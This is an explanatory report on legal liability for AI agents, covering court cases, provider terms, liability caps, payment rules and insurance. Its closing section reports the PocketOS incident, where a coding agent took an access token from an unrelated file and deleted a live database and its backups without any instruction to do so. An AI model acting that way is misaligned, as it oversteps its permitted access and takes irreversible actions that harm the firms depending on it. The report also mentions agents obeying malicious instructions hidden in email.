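Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. Its own program placed most of the exchange's standing offers to buy and sell, using prices from other exchanges. In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update the program, which lost its price data and stopped making offers. Six days later, when few offers remained, Quoine's software calculated that two customers who had borrowed the cryptocurrency ether might be unable to repay it. The software automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.

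That price came from B2C2, an English trading company. B2C2's director, Maxime Boonen, had designed its software to keep running without market data, so he had given it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether. The market rate was about 0.04. B2C2 sold 309 ether in 13 trades for 3,092 bitcoin, then worth more than $3 million. Quoine reversed the trades the next day. B2C2 sued because Quoine's terms made completed trades irreversible.

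Quoine argued that the trades were void because its customers had bought by mistake. That defence normally required proof that the other side knew of the mistake, or ought to have known and behaved unconscionably. Nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades until they were over. The judges decided, four to one, to look at what the programmer, Boonen, knew from when he wrote the program until the contract was made. They asked whether he knew or should have known, when he set the fallback price, that only someone making a mistake would accept it, and whether he meant to profit from that. The trial judge had found that Boonen was mainly protecting his company against the unexpected, so B2C2 won. The trial dealt only with liability, and the appeal judges set no damages.

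Jonathan Mance, a former deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, dissented. His test was what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened. B2C2's email to Quoine at 6.15 the next morning, about a "Major Quoine database breakdown", was good evidence of that. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", he wrote, and he would have let Quoine cancel the trades, since nothing suggested that this would harm B2C2 or anyone else. The majority thought his test artificial. Traders who let programs make their contracts have chosen not to check the terms beforehand, and the majority saw no reason for a court to let them do so afterwards.

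The founder's case is stronger than Quoine's in one respect, because her agent did not follow her instructions and got the quantity wrong, and quantity is a term of the contract. In Quoine's case, the majority also held that there was no mistake about the terms of the trades, because both programs had worked as designed and the customers were wrong only about how reliable the exchange was.

She would still probably lose on the majority's test. She would have to show that whoever programmed the supplier's system knew or should have known that an order like hers could only be a mistake, and meant to exploit it. A programmer who set no upper limit on orders most likely never considered such a mistake. It would not help her if a packer noticed the odd quantity an hour later, because the system would already have accepted the order. Mance's test would help her more, though her tenfold order is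 a less obvious error than a price 250 times the market rate.

The majority's approach also depends on B2C2's program being deterministic, meaning the same input always produces the same output, so a court could trace the price of 10 bitcoin to a decision Boonen had made. AI agents are not deterministic, so there may be no such decision to find. If the supplier used an AI agent to take orders, a court following *Quoine* would have to decide whether the relevant knowledge was that of the model developer, the application provider or the supplier's staff. The trial judge left open how the law should treat a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own". Mance's test is easier to apply to AI agents because it doesn't depend on finding a programmer.

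Singapore's decisions do not bind English courts. English judges would probably take both opinions seriously, however, as each relies heavily on English cases.

### Suing the company that sold the software

The plaintiff in *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley, is a Black man over forty with a disability. He applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that screened applicants through Workday's software platform, and all of them rejected him, often within minutes. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) recounts that in 2023 Mobley sued Workday instead of the employers, under the federal laws against discrimination by race, age and disability.

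Those laws cover employers and their agents. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal trial court for northern California, rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates, but she accepted that it could be the employers' agent. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), she found it plausible that Workday's customers had delegated to it their traditional job of rejecting some candidates and advancing others. The law firm Seyfarth notes that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces these laws, had supported this theory. In May 2025 Lin let the age claim proceed as a nationwide collective action. Chang puts the number of applications involved at about 1.1 billion.

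Workday has since tried to narrow the case, with mixed results. According to the law firm Duane Morris, Workday argued that it could not be liable under California's employment law if its customer would not be liable, and Lin disagreed. The employers' association ASE thinks an appeals court could overturn that ruling. Lin also dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants but allowed claims about Black applicants, women and people over forty, according to the news site CCStartup. In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, the employment lawyer Bussing sums up the March 2026 order as "not much, carry on". No court has yet found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone, and Workday has not had to pay damages.

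Even if Mobley wins, rejected applicants could still sue a business that uses such software, because an agent's liability is in addition to the employer's. They could sue both. A founder who screens a few mechanics may be safe because the federal laws on race and disability discrimination apply only to employers with at least 15 employees, and the one on age discrimination only to those with at least 20. But if she builds a screening tool and sells it to larger companies, she could be liable on Mobley's theory even if she works alone, because these laws count the employer's staff, not the agent's.

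### False statements in Google's AI summaries

Some of Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries displayed with its search results, falsely linked two Munich publishing companies to scams and dubious subscriptions, apparently because the system had confused them with other firms. Vetrugno (2026) reports in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that the Munich Regional Court, a court of first instance, ordered Google on 28 May 2026 to stop repeating the claims. Each violation could cost Google up to €250,000.

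German law had long protected Google from direct responsibility for what its search results show, because other people write the pages it lists. The Munich court refused to extend this protection to AI Overviews. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, the court reasoned that the summaries are newly worded, that they contain claims found in none of the sources, and that victims would otherwise have no legal remedy. The court also rejected Google's argument that users should check the answers themselves, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). Google says the summaries are meant to "reflect" what is already on the web, and in mid-June it was preparing to appeal the court's interim injunction (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*).

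An American judge had earlier ruled for the AI company in a similar dispute. ChatGPT had falsely linked the radio host Mark Walters to embezzlement in an answer to a journalist, who did not publish it. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia and lost in May 2025 because the judge found neither negligence nor actual malice, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator isn't liable for embezzlement hallucinations that journalist didn't publish*. The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because Walters had to prove fault to get damages, while the Munich publishers wanted an order to stop, which German courts can grant even if the defendant was not careless.

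The Munich court's reasoning would also apply to the bicycle shop. If its agent told a customer that a rival's brakes were under a safety recall when they weren't, the shop would have made a new false statement rather than passed one on. The founder could also be the victim, since a small shop can lose a lot of trade if a search summary wrongly calls it a scam. If the ruling survives an appeal, German businesses will have a fairly quick way to stop such summaries.

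### Amazon's attempt to keep out a shopping agent

Amazon's dispute with Perplexity is the only one of these cases about an AI agent that acts for its user on other companies' websites. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an optional AI assistant that can shop for the user. The browser runs on the user's computer. The assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the next step.

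Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products could not use the Amazon store. Perplexity's agent used it anyway, and Perplexity chose not to send the identifier that would have let Amazon recognise and block the agent. In November 2025 Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law that forbids intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, and under a similar Californian law. In March 2026 the trial court granted a preliminary injunction, reasoning that the agent had the customer's permission to enter the account but not Amazon's. The lawyer Kieran McCarthy called this decision "a shockingly poor effort" (*Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026).

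The appeals court first suspended the injunction and then, on 4 August 2026, set it aside. It held that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers, because its servers never communicated with them directly. The assistant could not have accessed them either, since the statute applies to persons and the assistant is "a tool, not a person". On that reasoning, it was the customer who accessed Amazon, using the assistant. The court did not decide whether a customer's permission is enough. The judges also noted that courts must read criminal statutes like this one narrowly, and that a ruling for Amazon could have exposed ordinary customers to prosecution.

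Amazon then asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the August ruling in place on 10 September. The August ruling returned the case to the trial court, where Amazon can still pursue its claims, but without an injunction in the meantime.

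Air Canada and Perplexity both argued that they were not responsible for their software's actions. Perplexity has succeeded so far because it could point to a customer who had given its assistant the task, whereas Air Canada had deployed its chatbot itself.

The ruling will make it harder for websites to shut out agents like Comet by suing the companies that make them. But it leaves a risk for a founder who uses such an agent to buy stock from a supplier. If she is the one accessing the supplier's website, she is also breaking any terms that forbid AI agents. The supplier could close her account or sue her for breach of contract without having to prove hacking.

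The result also depends on how the agent connects to websites, and many agents run on the provider's servers and connect from there. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the same appeals court held a company liable for continuing to send messages through Facebook on its users' behalf after Facebook had told it to stop. The judges in the Amazon case distinguished that decision but did not overrule it. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) advises companies that run agents to avoid direct connections between their own systems and other people's websites. It also notes that the court expressly left other claims open, including tort claims.

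### How much the rulings can tell a one-person business

The rulings differ a good deal in authority, and the biggest disputes are mostly the least settled.

| Case | Court | At stake | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Moffatt v. Air Canada* | Small-claims tribunal, British Columbia | C$812.02 | Decided in February 2024 |
| *Quoine v. B2C2* | Singapore's highest court | 3,092 bitcoin | Liability decided in February 2020 |
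| Liang's claim | Hangzhou Internet Court, first instance | 9,999 yuan | Final |
| *Mobley v. Workday* | US federal trial court | Damages not yet assessed | No trial yet |
| Publishers v. Google | Munich Regional Court, first instance | Fines of up to €250,000 per violation | Interim order; Google planned to appeal |
| *Amazon v. Perplexity* | US federal appeals court | Perplexity's access to the Amazon store | Injunction lifted; case continues |

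In *Mobley* the judge has decided only that some of the claims are plausible enough to continue. In the Munich and Amazon cases the courts ruled on what should happen before a full trial. The court in any of the three cases could still rule the other way after hearing all the evidence.

None of the defendants is a one-person business. More importantly for a founder, none of these rulings involves a business that paid its customer and then tried to recover the money from its software supplier. The *Moffatt* decision does not identify the chatbot's supplier, and the Hangzhou company had developed its own model, so the question could not arise. The cases therefore offer more guidance on whether a founder is liable to her customer than on who ultimately bears the cost.

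Small disputes seldom produce a published ruling. A lawyer's first hour can cost more than the item in dispute, so a sensible owner gives the refund. If the owner refuses and the customer sues, the case will probably go to a small-claims court, and in England and most of the United States those courts rarely publish their reasons. British Columbia's tribunal publishes its decisions, which is partly why lawyers around the world know about a dispute there over C$650 in air fares.

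The published cases are also not a representative sample, because they come disproportionately from parties who refused to settle, sometimes with weak arguments. Air Canada offered Moffatt a C$200 coupon, then defended the claim without submitting its own contract terms or any evidence about its chatbot. Its defeat is a poor guide to what would happen to a founder who had tested her agent and brought the records to the hearing.

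## What provider terms, payment rules and insurance policies say

Most losses caused by an AI agent are too small to take to court, so the founder usually has to ask for the money from the company that sold her the agent, her bank or card issuer, or her insurer. Each will base its answer on a document that she accepted earlier and probably didn't read closely.

### Who answers for the agent's actions

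OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all make the customer responsible for what an agent does. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, users decide what access and authority their agents have and are "responsible for actions they take". They must also supervise the agents as closely as the task and its possible consequences require, which includes reviewing what the agents do and write. A founder who uses an agent to avoid reading every email will find it hard to show that she supervised it closely enough.

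OpenAI also lets a shop set up a "Business Agent" in ChatGPT. It warns the public that other users create these agents, and that the agents may rely on content OpenAI doesn't control. If one gave wrong fitting advice, OpenAI would presumably tell the customer to complain to the shop.

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* make the customer responsible for "all activity under its account" and have no separate clause on AI agents. The customer must decide when a person should review the model's output before anyone uses it. It must also warn its own users to check factual statements independently, so a founder who builds her shop's agent directly on an Anthropic model needs such a warning in the chat window. This version took effect on 17 June 2025, according to *Anthropic Commercial Terms*, a page on ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to such documents.

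Google Cloud's current terms, which include a change dated 18 February 2026, make the customer "solely responsible" for an agent's actions and access, and for supervising it. A very small firm is more likely to use the Business Edition of Google's Gemini Enterprise, whose additional terms, dated 30 March 2026, contain a shorter clause to the same effect.

Coding agents pose the most obvious risk to a database of any agent product. Anysphere's *Terms of Service* cover Cursor, a coding agent now named Grok Build, according to the heading of Anysphere's *Master Services Agreement*. The product may include a feature that runs the code it writes without asking first. A founder who turns this feature on accepts all the risks, expressly including data loss, and must arrange her own safeguards, tests and monitoring. The terms are undated, but ConductAtlas (2026) records a version from 3 September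 2026.

None of these clauses binds the cyclist, who can still sue the companies behind the agent.

### A $60,000 loss under a twelve-month cap

The founder has a contract claim against her provider only if the provider broke a promise. Anthropic and Anysphere both supply their services "as is", without any warranty that they are accurate or free of errors. But in the May 2025 version of its Services Agreement, OpenAI promised that its services would match their documentation in all material respects. If the documentation described a confirmation step before deletions and the agent skipped it, a customer could argue that OpenAI had broken this promise.

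OpenAI replaced that version on 1 January 2026. The new version covers ChatGPT Business and API access to OpenAI's models, according to ConductAtlas (2026). It keeps the same exceptions to the liability cap (ConductAtlas, *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap*, 2026).

| Terms | Most the provider owes | Stated exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, business (May 2025) | Payments in the previous 12 months | Gross negligence, wilful misconduct, indemnities |
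| Anthropic, business (June 2025) | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | Indemnities |
| Anysphere, self-serve (undated) | Payments in the previous 6 months, or $100 if that is more | None |
| Google Cloud, pre-release features (2026) | $25,000, or the cap in the main agreement if that is lower | Any in the main agreement for injury caused by negligence, fraud or intellectual property |

Suppose the agent costs $100 a month and the deleted database costs the shop $60,000. A cap of twelve months' fees limits the founder's recovery to $1,200, or 2% of her loss, and Anysphere's six-month cap limits it to $600. The caps depend on what she has already paid, so a new customer can recover less. If the agent deleted the database after she had made three payments, the twelve-month cap would be $300. The cap would cover the whole loss only if she had paid $5,000 a month for a year.

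She may not even get the $1,200, because the terms also exclude some kinds of loss. Say that $35,000 of the $60,000 is lost sales, $15,000 is refunds and $10,000 is the cost of rebuilding the records. All three companies exclude lost profits. Anthropic also excludes lost revenue and lost data, so it could dispute the cost of rebuilding the records too. Any dispute with Anthropic goes to an arbitrator in San Francisco, or in Dublin for customers in Britain and most of Europe, and few people would hire a lawyer for that to recover $1,200.

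Providers have a reason to cap their liability. A company that charges $100 a month doesn't know what a customer's database is worth, which could be $500 or $5 million, or whether the customer keeps backups. The customer knows both. But covering customers' losses could cost fairly little. If one customer in a thousand lost $60,000 each year, paying them all in full would cost $5 per customer per month. Only the provider can add a confirmation step for everyone, and it has little financial reason to do so when the cap limits its liability to 2% of such a loss.

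### What the indemnities cover

Providers advertise that they will defend business customers against claims that the service or its output infringes someone's intellectual property, such as a photographer's copyright. These indemnities don't cover injuries, unwanted orders or deleted databases.

Even for copyright, a small firm may get less protection than a large one. OpenAI's indemnity for output covers API customers and those on its Enterprise, education and healthcare plans. The clause doesn't mention ChatGPT Business, the plan a small team would normally buy. Beta features have no indemnity. Google Cloud indemnifies customers for some "Generated Output", but its terms exclude an agent's actions from that category. The indemnity may therefore cover a picture the agent draws for the shop's website, but it doesn't cover anything the agent does with the picture.

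The customer also gives indemnities, which can cost her more than she could ever recover. Under the May 2025 agreement, customers had to cover OpenAI's losses and legal costs from third-party claims related to their content or to applications they had built. Suppose the founder had built her own agent on OpenAI's API and the cyclist sued OpenAI over the brake instructions. OpenAI could have asked her to pay for its defence and any damages. The cap did not apply to indemnities, so there was no limit on what she might owe OpenAI, even though it would have owed her at most $1,200. She could have argued that the indemnity did not cover OpenAI's own active negligence, because California courts usually require clear wording before they make one party pay for the other's.

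Under Anthropic's narrower version, the customer covers claims related to the data she enters or to uses that break Anthropic's rules. A shop that supplies product listings to OpenAI accepts the *Merchant feed terms of service*, which cap OpenAI's liability to the shop at $1,000 and require the shop to indemnify OpenAI.

### Personal plans and negotiated contracts

Many solo founders probably never accepted the business terms. According to Anthropic's *Trust & Compliance Center*, separate terms cover individual use of the Free, Pro and Max plans, including use of the coding agent Claude Code through them. A founder who pays for one of these plans with her own card is on consumer terms, even if she uses the agent only for work. Anthropic's consumer terms have limited its liability to six months' fees or $100, whichever is more, so on a $100-a-month plan the cap would fall from $1,200 to $600.

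She probably doesn't get a consumer's legal protection, even if her plan comes with a consumer contract. In the EU and Britain, a consumer is someone who acts mainly outside their trade or profession, and a woman who runs her shop's inbox through an agent is acting within hers.

Google similarly mixes business and consumer terms. Customers may use its Business Edition only for trade or professional purposes, but the basic contract is the general Google Terms of Service, which also covers personal accounts. ConductAtlas quotes the liability cap in those terms as the greater of $200 or the fees paid, though the figure is $500 in other recorded versions. A founder who paid $1,200 in fees is above both figures, so the cap would be $1,200.

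Large customers can negotiate different terms in an order form or a master agreement, and their lawyers often ask for a higher cap on liability for data losses. Anthropic allows changes in a document that both sides sign, but a provider has little reason to negotiate with someone who pays $100 a month. The standard formula also favours large customers, since one that pays $50,000 a month has a cap of $600,000 without negotiating.

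### When courts set the terms aside

US courts usually enforce liability caps between businesses, but they are less willing to when the provider behaved very badly. Anthropic's cap has no exception for gross negligence, but it applies only as far as the law permits, which for American customers means California law. California courts generally refuse to enforce a release from liability for future gross negligence, which they define as a lack of even scant care or an extreme departure from ordinary care. They would probably treat a cap the same way if it left the customer with almost nothing.

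In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), California's Supreme Court held that a contract can't limit damages for wilful injury. It also confirmed that businesses can limit what they owe for simply breaking a contract, which is what most of a founder's complaints against a provider would be about.

A New York case shows what can count as gross negligence when a cheap service fails. In *Sommer v. Federal Signal* (1992), a company monitored a Manhattan skyscraper's fire alarm under a contract that limited its liability. A dispatcher misunderstood a call from the building's engineer and ignored several alarm signals, and the fire spread. The state's highest court held that a jury could find this grossly negligent, in which case the limit would not protect the company. A single wrong deletion by an agent looks more like ordinary carelessness. The founder would have a much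 stronger case for gross negligence if the provider had received dozens of reports of deleted databases and still shipped the product without a confirmation step.

She could also argue that the terms are unconscionable, meaning too one-sided for a court to enforce. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* notes this possible challenge to terms that make the user solely responsible for an agent's purchases. Businesses seldom win this argument, but a small farming company did in *A&M Produce v. FMC* (1982). It had bought a tomato-sorting system that didn't work, and a California appeals court refused to enforce the seller's standard-form disclaimer of warranties and exclusion of consequential losses.

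English law gives businesses more help. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a company that deals on its own standard terms can rely on a cap only if the cap is reasonable. Courts consider each side's bargaining power, the provider's resources and whether it could have insured the risk. In *St Albans v ICL* (1996), a computer company supplied a council with faulty software that overcounted the local population. The trial judge put the council's loss at about £1.3 million, but the contract capped damages at £100,000. The courts found the cap unreasonable, partly because the company had £50 million of insurance. The cap was about 8% of the loss, four times the share in the founder's example. But the council's contract was worth far more than $1,200 a year, and a judge could find a low cap reasonable for a cheap subscription.

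A British founder may not be able to use the Act, because Irish law governs Anthropic's contracts with British customers. The Act overrides a foreign choice of law only in limited cases, such as when a company chose the foreign law mainly to avoid the Act.

The EU's main directive on unfair terms protects only consumers, but other laws protect some businesses. German courts review standard terms between companies and usually refuse to enforce an exclusion of liability for gross negligence. Since September 2025, some terms, including exclusions of liability for gross negligence, have also been non-binding under the EU Data Act when one business imposes them on another. The Act covers terms on access to data, the use of data and remedies for breaking data-related obligations. No court has yet settled whether a provider breaks such an obligation when its agent deletes a customer's records.

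If a court did set the cap aside, the founder would still have to prove a breach of contract or a tort. If the founder sued the model developer instead, the claim would usually fail because of the economic loss rule.

### When the agent pays from a business account

OpenAI's users are responsible for the purchases their agents make and must promptly report errors to their bank or payment provider. The bank's duties then depend on the kind of account and on whether the payment was unauthorised or a mistake.

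The Electronic Fund Transfer Act gives American consumers good protection against unauthorised transfers. A consumer who tells the bank within two business days of learning that a debit card is lost or stolen can lose at most $50. The limit rises to $500 after that, and a consumer who doesn't report a transfer within 60 days of the bank statement may face unlimited losses from later transfers. But the Act covers only accounts opened mainly for personal, family or household purposes, so the shop's business account has none of this protection. A sole trader who runs her business through a personal account might still have it, although her bank's terms may forbid this.

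The Act might not protect a consumer whose AI agent made the transfer anyway. A transfer doesn't count as unauthorised if the consumer gave the card or login to the person who made it, unless she had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's instructions. A bank would say that this exception covers an agent using its owner's login. The consumer could reply that an agent isn't a person, but she would then have to explain which other person made the transfer.

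Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code covers most transfers that a business sends from its account. If the bank and the business have agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure, and the bank follows it in good faith, the business normally bears the loss from a fraudulent payment. The business can avoid that loss if it proves that the fraudster did not get in through the business's staff or systems. A founder whose agent had obeyed malicious instructions hidden in an email would find that hard to prove.

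She also usually bears the loss if the agent simply gets the amount wrong. Suppose it pays $20,000 on a $2,000 invoice. She can pass the loss to the bank only if the two had agreed on a procedure for catching errors, she followed it, the bank didn't, and the procedure would have caught this one. Few small firms have such a procedure, which the similar rule in UETA also requires. She can still ask the supplier to return the extra $18,000, and the supplier will normally have to if she owed it nothing more.

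### Credit cards and chargebacks

A business credit card is safer than a business bank account. The federal $50 limit on a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use covers business cards too, although a firm with ten or more employee cards can agree to different terms. But use is unauthorised only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder got no benefit. The agency rules on the brake order therefore apply here too. If the founder gave the agent her card number to buy stock, the card issuer will say that the agent had authority, or at least appeared to a seller to have it.

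Cardholders can also dispute a payment under the rules of Visa, Mastercard and the other card networks. The cardholder complains to her bank, which chooses one of the network's permitted reasons and reclaims the money from the seller's bank, a process called a chargeback. The seller can send evidence in reply, and if the two banks still disagree, the network decides. Cardholders often have about 120 days to start a dispute.

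The permitted reasons cover fraud, faulty processing and a seller who didn't do what it promised. If the agent bought 100 brake sets and none arrived, the founder has a good case. If it bought 1,000 and the supplier sent 1,000, she has a poor one, because the supplier delivered what the agent ordered. Calling the payment fraudulent would be unwise, since the supplier can show that the order came from her account. The supplier might also stop selling to her.

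The same system applies when she is the seller. If a customer's shopping agent buys a chain from her and the customer denies approving it, she may lose the chain, the price and a dispute fee. In online sales, the seller usually bears the cost of fraud unless the cardholder confirmed the payment with their bank, for instance through a code or a banking app. An agent can't easily get that confirmation if it shops while the customer is asleep.

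British founders are better protected than American ones. Under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, banks can contract out of much of the protection against unauthorised payments for larger companies, but not for consumers or micro-enterprises. A micro-enterprise has fewer than ten staff and either turnover or a balance sheet of no more than €2 million. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, and the customer loses at most £35 unless she was fraudulent or grossly negligent. EU countries can choose whether to give micro-enterprises the same protection as consumers. These rules don't protect the customer against payments she consented to, and a bank could argue that she consented in advance when she connected the agent to her account.

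### What a signed mandate proves

Payment companies are trying to replace such arguments with better evidence. The Future of Privacy Forum describes protocols that let an agent show a seller what its user has authorised. Google published one of the best known, the Agent Payments Protocol, in September 2025. It uses mandates, digital records that a person signs with a secret key, often stored on their phone. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the record was signed with the secret key and hasn't been altered since.

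The first version of the protocol had two main kinds of mandate for buyers. A cart mandate lists the exact goods and price. The seller signs it first, promising to supply the goods on those terms, and the buyer signs it when she approves the purchase. An intent mandate covers purchases made while the buyer is away. She signs her conditions beforehand, such as the type of product, the highest price and an expiry date. The bank and card network receive a separate payment mandate, which shows that an agent took part.

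A cart mandate for 1,000 brake sets would be strong evidence against the founder, because she would have seen the number before she signed. An intent mandate for "100 brake sets, at most £2,200" would help her. The supplier's software could compare the order for 1,000 with the mandate and reject it. If it accepted the order anyway, the supplier could hardly argue that the agent appeared to have authority. But a mandate to "restock brakes, at most £25,000" would help the supplier, because a £20,000 order is within that limit.

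A signature shows which key approved which words, but not whether the founder understood them or the agent chose well. Software may also have drafted the mandate from her spoken or typed request, and could have introduced an error before she signed. Someone who steals her unlocked phone can also produce a valid signature. Mandates should settle many disputes about what a buyer authorised, but do little to settle disputes about bad choices an agent makes within the buyer's limits.

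The Future of Privacy Forum also recommends confirmation prompts, limits on purchase size and logs of an agent's decisions. It suggests that under UETA individuals may cancel an agent's purchase if they had no chance to prevent or correct an error. That seems too broad, because the right covers only human errors, not mistakes by the founder's own agent. The prompts are still a good idea because they prevent such mistakes.

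### Which ordinary policies may pay

A small American business usually has general liability insurance, often as part of a package called a business owner's policy. It pays for bodily injury, damage to other people's tangible property, and some other harms, such as defamation in advertising. It also pays for a lawyer to defend the business, and in a small case the legal fees can exceed the damages.

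The standard policy has no terms specific to AI, so for years it covered harm involving AI by default if it was a kind of harm the policy already insured. Insurers call this silent cover. It helps with only one of the shop's four incidents.

| Incident | General liability policy | Other policies |
|---|---|---|
| The refund | No, because the shop would only be keeping a promise | Perhaps professional liability, if a customer lost money by relying on wrong advice |
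| The brake order | No, because it is a trading loss | Usually none |
| The injury | Yes, unless an AI exclusion or another exclusion applies | Some AI liability policies |
| The deleted database | No, because the standard form does not treat electronic data as tangible property | Cyber insurance, if it covers accidents as well as attacks |

The last line depends heavily on the wording of the cyber policy. Many policies pay to restore data after a hacker or a virus has damaged it. Some also cover a "system failure" or an operator's mistake. The agent had permission to delete records and no outsider was involved, so a policy that requires unauthorised access would pay nothing. The founder should check what triggers the cover before she compares limits.

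If she sells software or advice, she may also have professional liability insurance, which covers clients' financial losses from her mistakes. A founder who builds agents for other shops needs this more than general liability insurance, because the harm her agents can do is mostly to data and money.

### The AI exclusions of January 2026

Verisk's ISO unit, which drafts the standard forms that many American insurers use, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Form CG 40 47 removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI. CG 40 48 removes only the cover for personal and advertising injury, such as defamation by a chatbot. CG 35 08 applies to a separate policy for products and completed work.

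The forms define generative AI as a trained system that can create content or responses, including text, images and code. Any agent built on a language model fits this definition. An old-fashioned chatbot that picks from prepared answers probably doesn't, because nobody trained it on data. American courts also often read "arising out of" broadly, requiring only a loose causal link. If the founder's policy includes CG 40 47, her insurer would very likely refuse the cyclist's claim, because the agent wrote the instructions he followed. If she had written the same wrong instructions herself, the policy would normally have covered her.

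The exclusions apply only if an insurer chooses to add them to a policy, so a founder who renewed in 2026 may or may not have one. An exclusion would appear as an endorsement, usually a page or two attached near the end of the policy, and the quickest way to find it is by its form number.

W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, has drafted a much wider exclusion for directors', professional and fiduciary liability policies. It removes cover for claims based on any actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI, including claims about AI-generated content and a company's statements about its AI. A professional who uses an AI tool for their work every day could have very little cover left under such a clause.

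### Buying cover for AI

Some insurers now sell the cover that others exclude. The Canadian company Armilla began offering AI liability insurance in 2025, with underwriters at the Lloyd's of London insurance market carrying the risk. It covers legal costs and damages when an AI system doesn't perform as expected. Armilla assesses the system first. In one example from the launch, a chatbot whose accuracy fell from 95% to 85% could trigger a payment. Founders have reason to read that condition closely, because an agent can stay 95% accurate and still send one customer dangerous brake instructions.

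The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, offers insurance to companies that have had their agents audited against its own safety standard, AIUC-1. At its launch in 2025, it advertised cover of up to $50 million. The insurance mainly suits companies that sell agents. A bicycle shop would benefit indirectly if its application provider bought a policy, because the provider would be more likely to be able to pay a claim, but the policy wouldn't raise the cap in the shop's contract.

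Cyber insurance may be the most realistic cover for a one-person firm to buy. In 2024, Coalition, which sells cyber policies to many small businesses, added wording to confirm that a security failure caused by AI counts as a security failure. This removes one possible dispute with the insurer, but it doesn't make an agent's ordinary mistake a security failure.

Insurers rarely publish prices for AI liability cover because they mostly quote for each customer, so it is hard to say whether the cover is worth buying. A founder could make a rough judgment by comparing the premium with her expected loss. If she thinks there is a 1% chance each year of a $60,000 loss, her expected loss is $600 a year. A $900 annual premium might still be sensible if such a loss would close the business. If the premium were $3,000, she would do better to pay for automatic backups and a cap on orders.

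Her estimate of that 1% shouldn't come only from the people who sell the policies. Insurers, brokers and companies that audit agents all earn more if the risk looks large, and they tend to report alarming cases without saying how many agents ran for a year without trouble. An insurer that excludes AI also has an interest in describing the risk as impossible to price. The fairest evidence would be records of claims paid and premiums collected, but the market is too young to have many.

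The founder should tell her insurer about the agent, whichever policy she buys. In the United States, an insurer may be able to cancel a policy from the start if the application contained an important false statement. In England, the Insurance Act 2015 lets an insurer reduce a payment in proportion if the business carelessly failed to mention something that would have led the insurer to charge more. A founder who paid £400 for a policy that should have cost £600 would receive two-thirds of her claim.

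## Incident reports from small companies

Small-business owners are more likely to post online about damage an agent has done than to sue over it. Most of the public evidence on who pays in practice comes from these posts, suppliers' replies and press coverage. The two best-documented cases are deletions similar to the one at the bicycle shop.

### PocketOS and the nine-second deletion

PocketOS is a small company whose software helps car-rental firms manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. It hit a login problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. The volume held the live database and its recent backups, according to founder Crane's account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production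 Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

Nobody had told the agent to delete anything. It searched PocketOS's files and found an access token, a kind of password for programs, in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web addresses through Railway, the cloud host that stored its data. But the token also allowed every other action in PocketOS's Railway account, including deletions. The agent sent one deletion request, Railway's software carried it out without asking for confirmation, and the data was gone nine seconds later.

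The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the firms rebuild reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails. Some newer customers had no account in the restored database, though the payment system was still billing them. Crane blamed Cursor and Railway, and contacted lawyers.

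Crane wrote his account before he knew that the data could be saved. Railway then recovered all of it, according to *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Railway employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab. PocketOS and the rental firms still bore the cost of more than 30 hours of disruption. Neither supplier seems to have announced any compensation, and there is no public sign of a lawsuit. The rental firms' contracts are with PocketOS, so they would probably bring any claim against it first.

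### What the agent was told and what it could do

When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it quoted one of its written rules, which prohibited "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them. Git is a program that tracks changes to code, and the agent had sent its request to Railway without using git. On a strict reading, the rule didn't cover the deletion, but the agent listed it among the rules it had broken.

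A broader rule might have helped, but it would still have been only an instruction, which a model takes into account but can break. A limit on access doesn't depend on the model's compliance. If the token had covered only web addresses, Railway's servers would have refused the request whatever the agent's reasons. Crane also concluded that such rules are "advisory, not enforcing".

Instructions and access also have different legal effects. An instruction is private, like the record company's limit on its agent in *Kidd*. It is good evidence of what the founder wanted, but the company the agent deals with never sees it. Railway saw a valid request from PocketOS's own account. It could argue that its customer had deleted its own data, on the theory that an AI agent is its owner's tool.

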